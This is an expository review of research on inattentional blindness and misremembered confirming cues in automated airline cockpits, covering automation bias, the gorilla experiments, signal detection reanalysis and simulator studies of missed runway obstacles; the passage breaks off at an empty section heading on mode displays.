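# Inattentional Blindness and Phantom Memory in Automated Cockpits

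## What pilots of automated aircraft must check, and two ways the checking fails

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing while attention is on something else. In phantom memory, a person later reports a confirming indication that was not present. Both errors matter in aviation because computers now steer the aircraft, navigate and monitor its systems for most of a flight, and the crew has to compare automated messages with the other readings on the panel. A pilot may miss a reading that contradicts a message, or may later remember a reading that supported the message when none did. It is hard to say where each error arises, since a pilot can fail to look at a reading, fail to take it in, give it too little weight or remember it wrongly.

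### From flying by hand to supervising computers

The first pilots relied mainly on what they could see and feel. They judged height, distance and weather by eye, and kept an unstable aircraft level with constant movements of stick and rudder. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) recounts that early airmail pilots often followed railway tracks, and that mail planes had one landing light slanted downward to show the rails at night. Instruments gradually provided information that the senses could not. An artificial horizon, for example, lets a pilot keep the wings level in cloud, where the eyes and the balance organs of the inner ear can conflict.

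Jets of the Boeing 707's generation had an autopilot for all three axes of rotation. The 727's generation added automatic landing and malfunction alerts. The Boeing 757 and 767 added the "glass cockpit", in which electronic screens replace many of the dials. They also added a computer that can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing.

Mosier describes this history as a change in what counts as good judgment. Pilots once had to judge the outside world accurately, such as the distance to a hill. Now they have to check that engine readings, flight mode and navigation data fit one another and the phase of flight. If they do, the pilot can usually trust them. Mosier argues, from cases rather than a count, that many if not most errors of judgment in electronic cockpits are failures to notice the one item that does not fit.

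Pilots of automated aircraft also lack some of the evidence that older aircraft gave them. NASA's *A320 Alerting Issues*, which tabulates the warnings and other signs of engine failures and fires in the Airbus A320, notes that when an engine fails in cruise with the autopilot on, neither the sidestick nor the rudder gives the pilot any cue to the uneven thrust.

### The systems and their displays

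The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a path, and the autothrottle sets engine power. The flight management system directs both. Pilots type in a route with target altitudes and speeds, and the system follows them without further input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the pilot of such an aircraft as a system manager, who monitors and steps in when plans change or something unexpected happens. To make a quick change, such as one ordered by a controller near an airport, the pilot dials a new heading, altitude, speed or rate of descent into a panel and selects the matching mode.

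A mode is a rule the automation is currently following, and the same aircraft can behave very differently under different modes. A small display called the mode annunciator shows which one is active. Pilots need it partly because the autopilot can change modes without a command. It does so when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, and it can do so when the pilot's settings would take the aircraft outside safe limits.

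An accident near Strasbourg in January 1992 shows how important this display can be. The pilots of an Airbus A320 apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they appear to have been in a mode that controls the rate of descent, where the setting "–33" commands 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate until it hit a mountainside. Mosier points out that the cockpit looks very much the same in either mode.

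Faults appear on another display, the engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS). *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017) describes the Boeing 777 version, a screen in the centre of the forward panel, directly in front of the thrust levers. It shows faults as text, with warnings in red, cautions in amber and advisories in indented amber. A new message appears at the top of its group and remains on the screen until the condition that caused it ends. The Airbus equivalent, ECAM, also lists the steps the crew should take.

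Berman and colleagues distinguish alerts from cues. An alert is a signal that the manufacturer designed to capture attention. A cue, such as a smell of smoke or a needle in an unusual position with no change of colour, also carries information about the aircraft, but nobody designed it to attract attention. Pilots cross-check by comparing what the automation reports with the independent readings that would confirm or contradict it, which often means comparing an alert with cues. A normal reading that contradicts an alert looks the same as it did a minute earlier, so it doesn't draw the pilot's attention as the flashing, chiming alert does.

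Crews also sometimes face many messages at once. In 2010 an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart after takeoff from Singapore, and the pilots spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts about hydraulics, electrics, brakes, fuel and flight controls. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) report in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* that the crew eventually set the listed actions aside and worked out which systems still functioned.

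### An example: the engine fire message

When an A320 displays a red message warning of a fire in the right engine, several other alerts accompany it. NASA's table lists flashing master warning lights, a light in the engine's fire pushbutton overhead, another light on the pedestal between the seats, an engine page that appears on a lower screen, and a chime that repeats until someone cancels it. Together these are only one piece of evidence for a fire, though a pilot might count them as several, because they all depend on the same heat-sensing loops at the engine. They come on together when both loops sense too much heat, when one senses too much heat and the other has failed, or when both fail within five seconds of each other. A leak of bleed air, the hot compressed air that other systems draw from the engine, can therefore set off all the alerts without a fire.

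Independent evidence has to come from elsewhere. The US Navy's *Engine and Related Systems Malfunctions*, training material for the T-45C jet trainer, lists indications that a pilot may use to verify a fire. The table below shows how they would look if a fire were damaging the engine, and how they would look if the warning were false.

| Indication | Fire damaging the engine | False warning |
|---|---|---|
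| Fire message and fire lights | On | On |
| Exhaust gas temperature | Rising or falling | Steady |
| Engine speed | Fluctuating | Steady |
| Fuel flow | Excessive | Normal |
| Oil pressure and hydraulic lights | May come on | Off |
| Smoke, seen from the cockpit or by people outside | May be visible | None |

The Navy material adds a test for a bleed air leak, which could be the cause if none of the secondary indications appears and the fire light goes out when the pilot reduces power.

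When a Boeing 767 abandoned its takeoff at Chicago O'Hare in 2016, the crew had consistent evidence from a sound, a witness and a sensor. According to SKYbrary's *B763, Chicago O'Hare IL USA, 2016*, the cockpit voice recorder picked up a bang, and the controller's reply to the crew's radio call contained the word "fire". Almost immediately, the EICAS showed a fire warning for the right engine. The captain called for the fire checklist about 20 seconds after the bang.

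A fire warning is harder to interpret when the engine readings are normal, because normal readings make a fire less likely but do not rule it out. A fire can burn around an engine before it affects how the engine runs, and NASA warns in its table that a running engine does not show that a fire warning is false. Airbus describes a real fire during which the engine readings appeared normal. The crew took 51 seconds to bring the thrust lever to idle, and almost two and a half minutes passed between the alert and the end of the fire procedure. Airbus suggests that the normal readings may have contributed to the delay.

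When a fire warning comes just after the aircraft becomes too fast to stop on the runway, NASA lists the same expected actions whether the warning is true or false: control the aircraft, fly the engine-failure profile, carry out the fire procedure, and land on one engine. A crew that shuts down a healthy engine in these circumstances may therefore have done what its training required. Other advice puts more weight on checking first. BALPA, the British pilots' union, wrote about suspect switches that can produce false fire indications and told crews to confirm and cross-check before acting. Under either approach, the shutdown alone does not show a failure of perception or memory without evidence of what the pilots knew about the other readings or said about them afterwards.

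### Names for the errors

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, defines two errors that automated aids make possible. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. For example, oil pressure falls, no message appears, and nobody looks at the gauge. A commission error happens when people follow a wrong automated directive or warning although other information contradicts it. For example, a crew shuts down an engine because of a false fire message, even though the engine's temperature, speed and fuel flow are normal.

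In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute both errors to what they call automation bias, the use of automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant searching and processing. Complacency is a related idea that means checking an automated system less than is needed to catch its failures. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A pilot who seldom looks at the engine readings on a quiet flight is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. A pilot who scans them regularly may still rely on a fire message alone when one appears.

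Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both acting on an automated message without verifying it and acting on it despite contradicting indications. Skitka treats these as competing explanations. People may cut the analysis short and never seek other information, or they may notice it and discount it in favour of the automated source. An action log that records only the shutdown would look the same in both cases.

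### Where the checking can fail

This section concerns two failures narrower than these categories. Pilots may miss contradictory data that the panel displays, or they may report confirming data that it did not display. Some pilots made such reports after NASA simulator sessions in the 1990s in which a false message led them to shut down a healthy engine. Mosier calls this false coherence, a tendency to see what one expects to see. But Mosier's evidence is what pilots "remembered" when they justified their decision. They may never have seen anything of the kind, even mistakenly, so seeing and remembering need to be examined separately.

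A pilot who sees a fire message may never look at the normal exhaust temperature displayed a few inches away. Or she may look at the reading, or call up the page that contains it, without noticing what it shows. This failure most resembles the inattentional blindness found in laboratory studies, where people overlook objects in plain view. She may also read the temperature correctly, know that it is normal, and decide that the fire detector is more trustworthy, which may be a sound judgment. Finally, she may misremember the temperature and tell an interviewer that it was high. She can make this last error whether she never looked, looked without noticing, or read the normal value and forgot it.

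No single record shows whether a pilot looked at a reading, whether she took it in and what she decided. Actions are the easiest to collect. They show what she decided, but they give evidence of looking only where she has to call up the reading. In the A320, for instance, pilots sometimes have to select the page with the oil pressure by hand, and the selection can leave a trace. For readings that are always in view, researchers need an eye tracker, which records fixations, the pauses of the eyes on one spot. If no fixation falls on the temperature, the pilot probably did not read it, although she could still have noticed a flash or a change of colour in her peripheral vision. A fixation shows that she looked, but not whether she took anything in.

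A glance too short for reading a number suggests that the pilot did not read it. A long look is weaker evidence of reading than it seems, because people can look at one thing while thinking about another.

To find out what the pilot was aware of, someone has to ask her soon afterwards. An experimenter can stop the simulator, blank the screens and immediately ask for the exhaust temperature. If the pilot correctly answers that it was normal but has already shut the engine down, she saw the reading and gave it too little weight to change her decision. If she doesn't know, she either never registered the reading or forgot it within seconds, though asking promptly makes forgetting less likely. However, a pilot who has faced one such question will expect another, and may check more carefully than she would on an ordinary flight.

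A later interview can show what a pilot has come to believe, and an experimenter can detect phantom memory by comparing her answers with a log of what the panel displayed. The interview is poor evidence about the earlier stages, because by then the pilot has made a decision that she may want to justify and may have discussed with others. Comparing her immediate and later answers would better show where an error arose. If she reports a high temperature seconds after looking at a normal one, the error arose in perception or very soon after it. If she first gives the correct reading but recalls a high one an hour later, the error arose in memory.

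## Laboratory experiments on inattentional blindness

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run laboratory experiments in which people look at something without seeing it. They give people a task that takes up their attention, put something unexpected in plain view, and afterwards ask whether they noticed it. The experimenter knows exactly what was on the screen, which is seldom true of a real flight. Establishing what participants saw is harder, because the usual evidence is their own answers to questions asked later.

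### From transparent films to the gorilla

In 1975 the psychologists Neisser and Becklen superimposed two films on one screen. One showed a hand-slapping game, and the other three people passing a basketball as they moved about a room. Viewers followed one game and pressed a button at every slap or pass. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025) recount in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* that viewers easily followed one game and ignored the other, and that people who had to keep their eyes still could do the same. This selection can't depend only on where the eyes point, since both games occupied the same part of the screen.

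Neisser later superimposed films of two basketball teams, one in black shirts and one in white, so that the players seemed to pass through each other. While viewers pressed a key for each pass by the black team, a woman carrying an umbrella crossed the scene for about four seconds. Viewers often missed her. More noticed her when she did a little dance, and fewer noticed a small boy with a can of soda who took her place. Simons writes in *Failures of Awareness* that researchers dismissed the implications because the films looked odd and ghostly, and that nobody built on the method for nearly 20 years.

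Mack and Rock used much simpler displays in the experiments they published in 1998. Participants looked at the centre of the screen and judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. After a few trials, an extra shape appeared with the cross, and the experimenters then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Over 80% of participants missed the shape in some of these experiments, according to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025).

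That result surprised vision scientists, who knew from other experiments that people quickly find an item with a unique colour or shape, however many other items surround it. *Jurassic Mark* (Boger, Most and Franconeri, 2021) attributes the discrepancy to what people know beforehand. People searching for a target know there is one and spread their attention over the whole display to find it. Mack and Rock's participants had no reason to look for anything but the cross.

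Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, addressed the complaint that Neisser's basketball films looked ghostly. They first repeated the transparent version, and most viewers missed the umbrella woman. Then they filmed both teams together with a single camera, so that everybody looked solid, and sent a woman in a gorilla suit through the middle of the game. About half of the viewers who were counting passes failed to notice her. In one version she stopped, faced the camera and pounded her chest, and was on screen for nine seconds. Viewers missed more in the transparent films than in the solid ones, so the early critics were right that transparency increased the effect, but it did not account for all of it.

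Skilled observers can miss unexpected objects in their own work, as well as in unfamiliar tasks such as counting passes in a film. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested radiologists in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules. Each scan had between 100 and 500 images and contained ten nodules on average. In the last scan, the experimenters faded a gorilla in and out over five images, close to a nodule and 48 times the size of an average one. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at the gorilla. The other eight may have missed it simply because their eyes never landed on it.

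Expertise may have helped slightly, since *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices who did the same search saw the gorilla. Only four of the 24 experts noticed it, which is too few to support a firm conclusion, but skilled basketball players also noticed the original gorilla more often than beginners did.

Eye tracking of people who watched the basketball film gave a result similar to that of the radiologists' test. Boger and colleagues cite a study in which people who missed the gorilla looked at it for about as long as people who noticed it. Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, lists several more experiments in which looking time did not distinguish the two groups. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe another eye-tracking study in which some viewers noticed the gorilla without looking directly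 at it. People can detect a large moving shape at the edge of their vision, but they can't read the digits on a gauge that way.

### Similarity, load and expectation

People notice an unexpected item more often when it resembles the things they are attending to. Psychologists call a readiness to notice certain features an attentional set. In the experiments that Boger and colleagues summarise, people tracked moving black shapes and ignored white ones, or the reverse. Those who tracked black were far more likely to notice an unexpected black shape than a white one, and those who tracked white showed the opposite pattern. Noticing rates for a grey shape fell in between.

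Nartker and colleagues found a large effect in a similar task, where people counted how often black or white squares bounced off the edges of a rectangle. When an unexpected shape matched the colour of the squares they were counting, 29% of people missed it, compared with 87% when it matched the squares they were ignoring. In *The influence of attention set, working memory capacity, and expectations*, Kreitz (2015) also replicated the effect with 120 people and found that those with more working memory were no more likely to notice the unexpected object.

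The effect has exceptions. Neisser dressed his umbrella woman in the colour of one team or the other, and this made no apparent difference to whether viewers noticed her. A unique colour doesn't guarantee notice either, since 28% of participants in one experiment missed a red shape that stayed in view for five seconds among black and white ones. *Gorillas in our midst* reports that an object close to where people were attending was no easier to notice than one farther away. Simons and Chabris took this as a sign that people attend to objects and events, not regions of space. If the same holds on an instrument panel, a pilot attending to a fire message would be little more likely to notice a normal temperature reading because it is a few inches away.

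Inattentional blindness also depends on load, the difficulty of the main task. Cartwright-Finch and Lavie found substantially more blindness under high load in both a cross task and a search task. *Blinded by the load* describes this work and a later experiment in which people tracked moving letters while an unexpected cross travelled straight across the screen. The share of participants who detected the cross fell from 71% with slow letters to 32% with fast letters.

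The effect of expectation is harder to isolate. Boger and colleagues showed people scatterplots in series of seven and asked whether the blue X's more often sloped forwards or backwards. This task gave participants a reason to ignore the green circles, which formed an obvious dinosaur in one plot in each of the third and fifth series. Another group saw the same kind of plots at the same speed but only had to watch for anything unusual.

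| Time each plot was in view | Missed the dinosaur while judging the blue X's | Missed it while watching for anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 of 15 | 5 of 20 |
| 2.5 seconds | 11 of 18 | 2 of 19 |

The dinosaur was evidently easy to see. But the second group, unlike the first, had nothing to judge and knew to expect something odd.

Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, separated the effects of attention and expectation by making the test item routine. Each observer tracked moving items through 300 trials, and the test item appeared briefly in half of them. If surprise were the cause of the blindness, observers should almost always have seen the test item after dozens of appearances. Rensink concluded that they missed it because they lacked attention, rather than because they didn't expect it.

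Simons found a compatible result in 2010 with a new version of the gorilla film. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that people who knew an unexpected event was likely were no better at noticing other unexpected events in the film, and may have been worse. Simons also showed the film to an audience of vision scientists. Most knew about the original gorilla, but most still missed at least one of the new unexpected events, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

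Knowing what to look for apparently helps much more than a vague warning that something may be wrong. *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* describes an experiment in which three groups watched the same display and counted rectangles crossing the middle of the screen, while lines in the background sometimes formed a simple face. People who knew nothing about the lines stayed unaware of them, those who had heard about the lines saw lines, and those who had heard about a face saw a face. *Magic and cognition*, a review of experiments with conjuring tricks, likewise reports that knowing the general structure of an event can reduce inattentional blindness.

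### Change blindness and failure to look

*Gorillas in our midst* treats inattentional blindness as a separate finding from change blindness, the failure to notice that something differs from one view to the next. To detect a change, a person has to keep some record of the earlier view and compare it with the present one, but noticing the gorilla takes no comparison. If the oil pressure falls while a pilot is looking away, and the pilot looks back without realising that the needle has moved, that is change blindness. A pilot who overlooks a steady, normal exhaust temperature that contradicts a fire message has made a different error, because the temperature has not changed.

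A participant who reports noticing nothing may also have failed to look. Nartker and colleagues point out that people in their online experiments will sometimes have missed the extra item because they blinked, sneezed, glanced away, or had to deal with a child or a smoke alarm. These people were blind to it in a sense, but not because they were attending to something else in the display. Experiments without an eye tracker count them with everyone else who reports noticing nothing.

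### What "did not notice" means

Someone who sees a gorilla and instantly forgets it will also report noticing nothing. Wolfe, one of the three researchers who tested the radiologists, proposed that people consciously see the unattended item but form no memory of it that they could report even moments later. This idea is called inattentional amnesia. Simons suggested another possibility, inattentional agnosia, in which people have some awareness of the item but don't register the features that would mark it as new or worth mentioning.

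In Rensink's experiment, the test items also worked as cues that could affect what observers did next. If observers had seen an item normally and then forgotten it, as the amnesia account proposes, the item should still have had its normal effect. But items that observers reported as unseen had a different effect from seen ones. Rensink concluded that the failure is mostly one of perception, which leaves room for some forgetting.

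Nartker and colleagues raised a different doubt. Someone who half saw a shape may answer no because she isn't sure it counts as unusual, because she couldn't describe it, or because a yes might suggest that she had neglected her task. To measure this reluctance, they used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell that something is there (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before they say yes (the criterion). The theory assumes that perception is noisy, so people have some misleading evidence even when nothing is there. Experimenters therefore need to know how often people say yes when no shape appears, which earlier studies of inattentional blindness had not measured.

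Their largest experiment included 10,830 people. Participants counted the bounces of white squares for about 17 seconds, and for three-quarters of them an orange or green shape crossed the display in five of those seconds. Of the people who had the shape in front of them, 71% said that they had noticed something. This is the hit rate, *H*. Of the people who had no shape, about 7.3% also said yes, after a small statistical correction. This is the false alarm rate, *FA*. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, which gives *z*(0.71) = 0.55 and *z*(0.073) = −1.45. Then:

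Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*) = 0.55 + 1.45 = 2.0

Criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)] = −½ (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

A sensitivity of zero would mean that people said "yes" equally often with and without the shape. A criterion of zero would mean that they favoured neither answer, and a positive one means that they favoured "no". If the same people had kept their sensitivity of 2.0 but had a criterion of zero, the theory predicts hits of about 84% and false alarms of about 16%. The share who appeared blind would have fallen from 29% to 16% with no improvement in their ability to see the shape.

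The calculation has to treat thousands of people as one observer, since each person can have only one truly unexpected trial. It also doesn't show whether the people who said no had seen anything. To test this, Nartker and colleagues made people guess. In a version of the cross task, a red line appeared at the left or right edge for a fifth of a second, and 107 of 374 people said that they had noticed nothing unusual. When those 107 had to choose a side, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, 58.5% of the people who said they had noticed nothing unusual picked the right colour.

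With the orange and green shapes, which stayed in view much longer, people who had said no still did slightly better than chance on colour and shape. Their sensitivity was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape, equivalent to about 52% and 55% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. They could not reliably say which side the shape had been on.

One reviewer, whose comments the journal eLife published with the paper, took the same numbers as evidence that inattentional blindness is real. In the red-line experiment, 68 of the 107 people chose the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If the 39 were guessing, about 39 of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses too, which leaves 29 people who had some information. Counting those 29 as noticers lowers the rate of blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. For the orange and green shapes, the same adjustment lowers the rate by less than three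 percentage points. Nartker and colleagues reject the adjustment because it sorts people into those who saw and those who didn't, when in their view awareness comes in degrees. They may well be right about awareness, but by either method the people counted as blind had little information about the object, at least for objects that stay in view for seconds.

The reviewer and the researchers also disagreed about 204 people who located the red line better than chance despite being highly confident that they had noticed nothing. Eighteen of them were also highly confident about which side it was on, and 14 of the 18 were right. The reviewer suspected that these 18 had misread the confidence scale, and expected the effect to disappear without them. Nartker and colleagues replied that confident noticers hardly ever made the corresponding mistake, and that a person can be sure there was nothing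 there and equally sure that, if there was anything, it was on the left. The group of 204 is still hard to interpret, because in the researchers' own data the 601 people who were only moderately confident that they had noticed nothing showed no reliable sensitivity, and one would expect them to know more than the most confident group.

A second reviewer objected that many earlier experimenters had asked more than one yes-or-no question. Simons and Chabris, for example, followed up with several. Nartker and colleagues replied that further yes-or-no questions produce the same reluctance, perhaps more, since people dislike taking back an answer.

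The same reviewer asked whether correct guesses show awareness, because people can also guess above chance about images shown too briefly for them to report. Older experiments give this worry some support. In *Processing without noticing in inattentional blindness*, Wood describes work by Moore and Egeth in which the grouping of background dots influenced how people judged the lengths of two lines, even when they had not noticed any pattern in the dots. Nartker and colleagues now call their claim about awareness tentative. eLife's final assessment of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* rates the evidence as convincing for the narrower conclusions that some information survives and that people lean towards saying no when asked whether they noticed anything. Simons, who was not involved in the study, accepted in The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness,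 large study suggests* that awareness is not all-or-nothing.

The narrower conclusions still complicate any interview with a pilot. A pilot who says "I didn't notice the temperature" may have had a faint impression of it and not trusted it. A claim to have noticed something also needs checking. Boger and colleagues asked their participants about a gorilla that none of the plots contained. Of the 17 people who reported the dinosaur in the easiest condition, five also reported the gorilla. Their answers may reflect carelessness or eagerness to please rather than false memory, but they show why experimenters have to ask about things that were never there.

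### Irrelevant objects and relevant readings

The gorilla was irrelevant to the radiologists' task, as the unexpected shape was to judging which arm of a cross was longer. People are less likely to miss an unexpected event when it is relevant to their task. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness* reports an experiment in which 171 people monitored security-camera footage. In it, 55% missed an unexpected event that was relevant to their task, and 79% missed one that was not. Experienced operators were no better than novices at noticing the relevant event; 61% of them missed it, compared with 50% of novices, a difference within the margin of error.

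An object's importance also seems to affect whether people notice it. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. Only 10% failed to report a child running towards the road, but more than half failed to report an adult or a child standing beside it.

Professionals can also miss things that are relevant to their work. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five radiology papers in which the unexpected objects include gorillas and clinically important findings, such as a large breast mass. Pilots who overlook an aircraft on the runway in a simulator similarly miss something unexpected but very important. Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) report in *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness*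 that people can miss even a conspicuous item they are searching for when it appears in a setting they did not anticipate.

An engine reading is even more familiar. The pilot knows where to find the exhaust temperature and what it means, and she has practised checking it. After a fire message, the only unexpected thing about it may be its value, because it is normal when she has reason to expect it to be high. Participants in the classic experiments missed something that nobody had asked them to find, so those experiments did not test whether a pilot would overlook an unexpected value on a reading she was trained to check.

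## Flight simulator and eye-tracking studies of pilots who miss visible information

Researchers use flight simulators to test whether trained pilots notice things that matter to a flight, such as another aircraft on the runway or the wrong mode on the annunciator. Many have judged this from what the pilots did or said. Others have also tracked the pilots' eyes, which helps distinguish a pilot who never looked at something from one who looked at it and still missed it.

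### Head-up displays and obstacles on the runway

A head-up display shows speed, altitude and other flight data on a transparent screen in the pilot's forward view. Pilots can read the data without looking down, but they see the outside world through a layer of symbols. Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, tested whether pilots using a head-up display would notice something unexpected.

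Eight airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 727 through low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. They made 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. On some approaches the researchers introduced a problem, such as a misaligned display or a wide-bodied aircraft on the runway. Two of the eight pilots did not see the aircraft when using the head-up display. The average response time was 4.13 seconds with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. Yet the pilots followed the approach path more accurately with the head-up display in every condition.

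Two pilots are too few for a reliable miss rate, and Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, note that the result came without a test of statistical significance. Kennedy gives a higher miss rate, half of the pilots at the controls with or without the display, but the experimenters' abstract gives two of eight. The head-up display also differed from the conventional instruments in both what it showed and where, so the experiment varied two things at once.

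Later experiments found the same effect. In a similar test by Weintraub, Haines and Randle in 1985, six of eight pilots using head-up symbols failed to see a jet on the runway. In 1995, Wickens and Long isolated the effect of the symbols' position by showing pilots similar symbols either head up or lower down. Wickens and Ververs (1998) report in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* that pilots with the head-up version responded more slowly to a jet that unexpectedly taxied onto the runway.

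Wickens and Ververs found an advantage for head-up displays when pilots knew what to watch for. In their first experiment, 20 pilots flew a simple cruise simulation and pressed a button whenever a distant aircraft appeared ahead, which happened dozens of times. With the head-up display, the aircraft always appeared behind the symbols, but pilots still detected it better than when the symbols were lower down. A second experiment with more realistic optics gave the same result, although extra data on the display made detection worse in both positions.

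Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that compared equivalent information on head-up and head-down displays. Head-up displays helped with most tasks, but they made pilots worse at detecting entirely unexpected events on final approach. Fadden and colleagues describe this as a form of cognitive tunnelling, in which attention stays on the symbols although the outside scene lies in the same line of sight. Viewers of Neisser's superimposed ball games similarly kept their attention on one game although the other overlapped it.

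Wickens and colleagues later pooled the results of 25 simulator studies and found mixed results. Pilots missed 36% of events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one. But for the first surprise of an experiment, the nearest equivalent of an entirely unexpected event, they missed 37% with the display and 48% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The display made pilots miss more only among later events, where they missed 40% with it and 28% without it.

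The comparison may have been biased against conventional panels. Several of the studies without a head-up display gave pilots a "highway in the sky", which draws the route as a path through the air and keeps pilots' eyes on the panel. Pilots using this display missed 45% of outside events, compared with 22% for pilots without it. Head-up displays probably make outside events harder to notice, but the evidence does not show whether this happens only when the events are completely unexpected.

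Head-up displays seem to affect pilots' responses much less when alerts are designed to capture attention. In *Pilots' Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays*, 12 pilots flew an A320 simulator, and in one engine fire scenario they took 3.98 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 3.57 seconds with the ordinary display.

### Events outside and inside the cockpit

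In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 26 studies, largely the same research that Wickens and colleagues had analysed, and found that pilots missed 32% of unusual events. Every event was clearly visible to anyone who expected it and looked in the right place. The miss rate depended on where the event happened and whether the pilot had already encountered another one in the same experiment.

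| Where the event happened | Missed when it was the pilot's first | Missed when it was a later one |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| On the instrument panel | 41% | 41% |

After one surprise, pilots were much better at noticing the next one outside the window, but no better at noticing one on the panel. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots were already half expecting instrument faults when they came to the simulator, because such faults are far more common in real flying than an aircraft in the way. If so, this general expectation was of limited help, since pilots still missed two in five faults. That would fit the laboratory finding that a vague warning helps much less than knowing what to look for.

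Hooey and colleagues chose events with a clear beginning and an obvious response, such as a warning light coming on. They left out events that pilots could diagnose only by combining several cues, so these rates don't cover the problem that a false engine fire message creates. Many of the studies also tested one pilot in a light aircraft, and a crew of two would probably miss fewer events.

Four of the studies tested whether pilots would catch errors in instructions from air traffic control. Pilots missed 69% of the errors when the instruction arrived only as text on a screen and 38% when they also heard it. Some instructions were impossible to follow, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the current one. Others were possible but inappropriate, such as an order to turn onto an occupied taxiway, and pilots missed 85% of these when they had only the text. A pilot has to read an instruction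 to carry it out, so many of these pilots probably read the words but didn't recognize what was wrong with them.

### Automation and runway incursions

Kennedy and colleagues at NASA investigated whether automation makes people more likely to miss something on the runway. They first reported their experiment in 2014, and *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, by Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, added the results of a second run. Sixty non-pilots went through the last five minutes of a simulated landing at Louisville. One group only monitored while the automation controlled both path and speed. Another group steered while the automation held the speed, and a third controlled both by hand.

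About ten seconds before touchdown, an orange and white truck drove from a taxiway onto the runway in front of the aircraft. The screens went blank just before landing, and participants reported on a questionnaire whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. Of the 20 people in each group, 17 missed the truck with full automation, 10 with partial automation and 15 with manual control.

Participants rated full automation as the least demanding condition and manual control as the most demanding. Laboratory experiments had already linked inattentional blindness to heavy load, and Kennedy and colleagues concluded that people with too little to do can miss as much as people with too much. In an earlier driving simulation by Kennedy and Bliss, people who found the task undemanding were also more likely to miss a relevant event.

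Kennedy later rescored the same questionnaires for a doctoral dissertation. The first scoring had used only the two questions about the runway. This time Kennedy also counted people as having noticed the truck if they described it anywhere else in their answers.

| What participants did | Missed the truck, first scoring | Missed the truck, rescored | Missed an aircraft in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
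| Monitored full automation | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Steered, with automatic speed control | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Controlled path and speed by hand | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Eighteen people had evidently seen the truck but mentioned it in the "wrong" place, perhaps because they did not think of it as being on the runway. Counting them as having seen it reduced the number who appeared blind to it from 42 to 24. This number therefore depended heavily on how the researchers interpreted the answers, as it did in the laboratory experiments on people's reluctance to say yes.

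After the rescoring, only the difference between full and partial automation was statistically reliable. The difference between full automation and manual control, 12 misses against 8 with 20 people in each group, could easily be real, but the experiment may have been too small to confirm it. The people who flew by hand did not report extreme pressure. They rated their workload at 40 out of 100 on average, compared with 25 for those who only monitored.

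In the second run, a small aircraft flew across the runway instead of the truck. By then, participants had answered a question about objects on the runway, which gave them a strong hint. The fully automated group improved most and rated the task as more demanding than before. Kennedy and colleagues infer that people who only monitor have spare attention they can redirect when they know they need to, while people who fly by hand have little to spare. Because the truck always came first, the improvement may also have occurred because the aircraft was easier to see, but that would not explain why the people flying by hand hardly improved.

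The miss rates themselves should not be applied to airline crews, because none of the participants was a pilot or had been taught how to abandon a landing. Pilots learn to check that a runway is clear, although some in the head-up display experiments also failed to see an obstacle.

Kennedy's dissertation also examined pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. Among the 50 participants with usable recordings, the odds of missing the truck were about four times as high with each millimetre decrease in pupil diameter. If one person who missed the truck were compared with one who saw it, the person who missed it would have the narrower pupil about 69% of the time.

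Kennedy suggests that a cockpit could use such measurements to detect when a pilot is likely to miss something. However, the recordings came from the eight seconds after the truck started to move, a period Kennedy chose to capture the pupil's response to seeing it. Noticing the truck may have caused the wider pupils. To test whether pupil size predicts a miss, researchers would have to measure it before the truck moves.

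### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

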